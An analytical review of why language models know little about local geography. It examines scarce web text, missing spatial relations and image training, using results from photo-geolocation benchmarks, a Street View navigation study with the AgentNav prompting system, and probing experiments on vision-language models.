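The scarcity of text about some places is the best supported of the four explanations. Kandpal and colleagues showed that a model's accuracy falls when they delete the relevant documents from its training data, and no similar experiment exists for the other three explanations. Scarcity also explains why models do better on countries than on cities, since even a country as small as Luxembourg is mentioned millions of times.

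Some facts found on maps are more likely than others to be missing from web text. A gym's address is probably on its own website, so LimoBench doesn't show that models fail because the web lacks it. Information about how streets connect is more likely to be missing. Moratz and colleagues had to use a map to write their sentences about which streets meet, and those sentences helped models find many routes they had missed.

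The evidence that text lacks spatial relations is suggestive but indirect. General text about stars hardly reflects their positions, but a model trained on hundreds of statements about every point in an invented town does form a map. Nobody has tested this in a real city by comparing restaurants on the same streets that have many reviews with those that have few. If rare text is the main problem, models should locate the much-reviewed restaurants far better. If the main problem is the lack of spatial relations, models should describe the food at those restaurants more accurately but locate them nearly as badly as the others.

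The remaining explanation for the scale gap is that some local knowledge has never been written down, though this is still mostly conjecture. People know things about their streets that no web page contains. But the answers in GPSBench, LimoBench and LocalBench all came from databases or pages already online, so a lack of unwritten knowledge can't explain the models' errors on those tests.

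## What changes when models also learn from images

A photograph of a bakery can show the bank next door, even if nobody has written that they are next to each other. If models do poorly on cities because people leave such details out of text, training them on photographs as well should help. LeCun's argument about how much a child sees supports the same conclusion.

The street tests give some reason to doubt that learning from images helps much. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash all accept pictures, so their training must have included some, yet none scored above 12% on LimoBench without tools. Models seem far more capable when a test shows them a photograph and asks where it was taken.

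### Locating a photograph

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) claims that language models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". The company, which develops Claude, tested this on 6,000 Flickr photos with known locations. It left out pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups, and balanced the rest across continents. The models had no access to search, maps or metadata.

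| | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players | 151 km | not given |

GeoGuessr is an online game in which players work out where a Google Street View scene is. The players and the models saw different pictures, so the comparison is rough. The players could also look around and move along the street, which should have helped them. But Street View covers dull stretches of road, which are probably harder to locate than the places people tend to photograph and post. Memorised photos probably don't explain the models' scores, because Anthropic found a similar spread of results on pictures from after the models' training data ended.

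Models locate some photos much more precisely than others, evidently because some contain a clue that identifies the exact place while others reveal only the region. Mythos Preview's median error is 37 km. If its errors followed the normal distribution used earlier for country and city scores, only 0.05% of its answers would be within 1 km, but the actual share is nearly 500 times as high. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi places far more photos within 1 km, so a model can be better at identifying exact places without being better at identifying regions.

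One of the photos showed a pub in Cape Town called the Stags Head. Mythos 5 located it correctly, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 focused on a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, and Opus, after some confusion, chose Melbourne. As with Akure and Emure-Ekiti, the two models favored the better-known place. Here they could read the name in the picture but didn't know which pub it belonged to.

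A model can also answer within 1 km without knowing the streets. In the part of West Lafayette that LimoBench covers, a model that always answered with the centre would be within 1 km of about 11% of evenly spread places. Anthropic saw this happen in a companion test, in which models with a search tool had to locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of posts. At least one model reliably placed 135 of them within 1 km. Most of those users had named a venue, a street or a university hall, but Anthropic attributed 23 of the results mostly to luck, because the model had worked out the metropolitan area and answered with the city centre, which happened to be near the user's home.

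### New photographs and search tools

Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested Anthropic's claim in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, a study for Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group that specialises in locating photos and videos. They gave 52 photos that nobody had published online to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Mistral and Moonshot AI, and to two specialised systems, GeoSeer and GeoCLIP. They asked for a single pair of coordinates for each photo.

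Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the 52 photos within 25 km of the correct location, and several placed at least ten within 1 km. None came close to finding the exact spot every time. Postma and Ramalho conclude that models are very good at finding the general area but that people still have to confirm the location.

GeoGuessr's scoring formula gives nearly the same points for an error of 500 metres as for one of 5 km, so a model can score well without street-level knowledge. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, in which reducing the error from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as reducing it from 500 km to 50 km.

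Search tools can raise a model's photo scores without adding to its knowledge of geography. Google AI Mode, a search product, won Bellingcat's August 2025 round. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, it was the only system to recognise the Dutch beach town of Noordwijk in one photo, while two versions of GPT-5 named a beach in France. Most of the models tested in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* seemed to search by describing the image in words and looking for those words online, whereas an ordinary reverse image search compares colours, shapes and textures directly.

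For *AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), the Chinese news site The Paper tested AI geolocation on ten photos from its staff's phones. For a picture of the Chilean coast, ChatGPT identified a pier and found a government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and a boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form when moist wind crosses mountains. The testers found search quicker when a photo contained something man-made. When a photo showed only hills and vegetation, they preferred the models to read the picture directly, because a search based on a wrong guess tends to find more support for it.

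ChatGPT's median error was 0.39 km, compared with 259 km for Gemini and 420 km for DeepSeek. It placed six photos within 1 km and only one more within 25 km, which again suggests that it either identified a place or was far off. Ten photos, tested once, are too few to rank the models. Still, Gemini missed even the photo that the human checkers had rated the easiest, guessing Japan for a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles.

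### Recognising a place and knowing where it is

To locate a photo, a model has to identify the place and recall its position. It could do the first without the second, as a tourist may recognise the Louvre in a photograph without being able to walk there from the Eiffel Tower. When a model does both, it may have learned the position entirely from text.

*MultiGlobeQA* includes 269 questions in which a picture replaces the name of the place. When models had the map facts and could run code, the best score on these was 54.6%, compared with 61.6% on the questions in words. The picture questions contain a different mix of tasks, so the replacement may not account for the whole difference. In *Tanawpamana* (2026), a test on heritage sites in the Philippines, models identified the area a site is in much more reliably from its name than from its photo. This suggests that they had learned the location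 through words and often failed to connect the picture with the name.

*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for this connection inside the networks. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues took 5,000 photos from Flickr and 5,000 from a collection of landmarks, limited the number from any one area, and fitted the same kind of linear probe that Gurnee and Tegmark used on place names. Most networks trained only on images had an average $R^2$ below 0.3. The larger networks trained on images and text averaged above 0.4, and scores reached 0.8 for landmarks and street scenes.

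MetaCLIP-huge, which learned from images and their captions, has 600 million parameters, but it beat an image-only network with 7 billion parameters trained on the same dataset, so size doesn't explain the difference. Captions often name the place, so a network can learn from them which visual details go with which location. Without captions, it can learn that two streets look alike but is much less likely to encode that both are in Lisbon. Only the networks that had also learned from words picked up location information from photos of signs and written text.

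How much location information remains in the later layers depends on what the model is asked. In Gemma 3, it faded until the probe did worse than guessing the average. When Locatelli and colleagues added a request for the photo's latitude and longitude, the decline was much smaller, and in Qwen2.5 the score for landmarks rose to 0.88. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that such a request made almost no difference when they gave Llama-2 a place's name. A name may bring up the location automatically, while a photo can prompt many other questions, such as what the people in it are doing.

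All of these probes work on a world scale. If the north–south spread is 2,500 km, as assumed earlier for the Llama-2 world map, an $R^2$ of 0.8 still means a typical error of about 1,100 km. So although the study shows a lot about how text helps a network locate pictures, it doesn't show whether a network can learn a city's layout from pictures.

### Finding the way through street images

Navigation comes closer to testing layout, because a traveller has to know how places connect. *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* (Dalal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the Street View network in New York, Tokyo, Vienna and São Paulo. In each city, the test uses 100 pairs of starting points and destinations, about 2 km apart by street. At every intersection, the model receives one photo and a compass heading for each street it could take. It gets no map, directions or landmark labels. It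 fails if it hasn't reached the destination after 150 decisions. The average route needs 44 to 80, depending on the city.

Six models tried this with a plain prompt and with a system called AgentNav. AgentNav gives the model a record of its earlier moves and tells it to write down three things before choosing a street: the exact location of the destination, its own estimated position, and walking directions from one to the other. These are the success rates for four of the models, without and with AgentNav:

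| | New York | Tokyo | Vienna | São Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% → 92% | 5% → 17% | 2% → 32% | 5% → 22% |
| GPT-5 | 54% → 94% | 10% → 30% | 11% → 56% | 7% → 29% |
| o3 | 48% → 95% | 7% → 27% | 9% → 38% | 6% → 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 7% → 32% | 2% → 12% | 0% → 12% | 2% → 9% |

(The paper also gives an efficiency score that can't exceed the success rate, but for o3 with the plain prompt in New York it does, at 0.490 against 48%, so at least one of those figures is wrong.)

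Dalal and colleagues added the parts of AgentNav one at a time for GPT-4.1 in New York. Records of earlier moves raised its success rate from 15% to 35%. Writing down the destination's address raised it to 66%, and the full set of instructions raised it to 92%. Other prompting methods helped much less. Step-by-step reasoning reached 21%, self-criticism at most 22%, and seven carefully written prompts without the three instructions between 19% and 30%.

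GPT-4.1 must therefore have learned a good deal about Manhattan that it didn't use with the plain prompt, much as GPT-4 didn't use the coordinates of Portland and Toronto. Part of the gain may come from splitting a hard task into easier ones, since AgentNav estimates the position in a separate request at every third decision. But the facts about the city still had to come from the model or the photos.

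It is less clear how much of a map this requires. In the paper's sample prompt, the model is at 9th Avenue and West 57th Street and has to reach Grand Central Terminal. If it knows that the station is at 42nd Street and Park Avenue, and how Manhattan numbers its streets, it can work out that it should go south and east. The photos show street signs, and the compass headings identify the right option. A model could therefore do much of this task with the station's address and a rule about street numbers, much as spelling alone predicted some locations in Garg's analysis of New York.

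The other three cities don't have Manhattan's numbered grid, and success there is much lower even with AgentNav. In Vienna, only 55% of GPT-5's choices moved it closer to the destination, compared with 83% in New York, and the limit of 150 decisions allows many wrong turns. Dalal and colleagues also describe a model in Tokyo that couldn't work out its position from Japanese signs and went round in a loop. In other failures, models stuck to their first plan when the photos no longer matched it.

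Better prompting can only bring out what a model has already learned. AgentNav works best for well-known destinations in a city that people have described at length. Dalal and colleagues tested no model trained without images, so their results don't show whether the models' knowledge of Manhattan came from photographs or text.

### The same model with and without pictures

A clean test of whether images help would be to train the same network twice on the same text, once with pictures and once without, and then ask both versions the same written questions about streets. Comparing a new model that accepts images with an older text-only model can't isolate the effect of images, because the new model is usually also larger and trained on more text.

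Several studies partly isolate the effect of training on images. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) uses spatial questions in words to compare Qwen models with versions trained further on images. The versions trained on images scored higher, with 45.5% against 42.6% at 72 billion parameters and 42.1% against 37.9% at 8 billion. The models in each pair have the same size and starting point, but the further training also included more text.

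Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained networks on 250 billion tokens of text, with or without 75 billion tokens of image data. Among the larger networks, those trained with images did better on written questions about mazes and maps, but about the same on average on general text tests. The image data came with captions and articles, so these networks were also trained on extra text.

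*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, removed this problem by training networks in pairs. Both networks in a pair had the same design, captions, articles, data order and amount of training, but one had blank padding in place of the pictures. At the largest size, with 3 billion parameters active at a time, the network trained on real pictures scored 44.3% on written spatial questions, and the one trained on blanks scored 39.9%. Their general language scores were close.

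Learning from images helped with some skills more than others. Averaged over training, it raised the largest network's scores by about 3 points on navigation, 3 on locating objects and 5 on planning, such as working out how to stack blocks in a given order. It added almost nothing on average to geometry, simple spatial relations and everyday physics. Among the smaller networks, the advantage ranged from slightly negative to 3.6 points, with no steady trend. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because there was only one pair of networks at each size.

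Training on images seems to improve some reasoning about space even when the question is all text. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) adds causal evidence from models trained on both text and images. Removing a direction that image training had introduced into their activations made them worse at written spatial tasks but not at comparable logic tasks.

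Most questions in *More Than Seeing* are about a small invented layout described in the question itself, so they test reasoning more than knowledge of real places. A model could learn from photographs how turns and positions combine without learning where any real place is.

The way these networks train may also keep them from learning much about streets. Wu and colleagues penalise only wrong predictions of words, not of pictures. If a photo shows a bakery and the bank next door, but the caption is "best croissants in town", recognising the bank doesn't lower the penalty, so training does little to make the network store the fact that the bank is there. Photographs could then leave much the same gaps as text, because people choose what to write in the captions. Nobody has tested this explanation for real streets.

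The method of *More Than Seeing* would make such a test possible. Researchers could train three networks on the same captions from one city, pairing them with the matching street photos, blank images, or photos of a different city. They would then ask each network, in words, which shop is opposite the bakery or how to walk from the school to the station. If only the local photos improved the answers over blank images, the network would have learned the streets from pictures. If photos of the other city helped just as much, the gain would come from better spatial reasoning. Researchers could also repeat the experiment while training the networks to predict the next view along a street. This would show whether a network learns more of the layout when captions alone no longer determine what is useful to remember.
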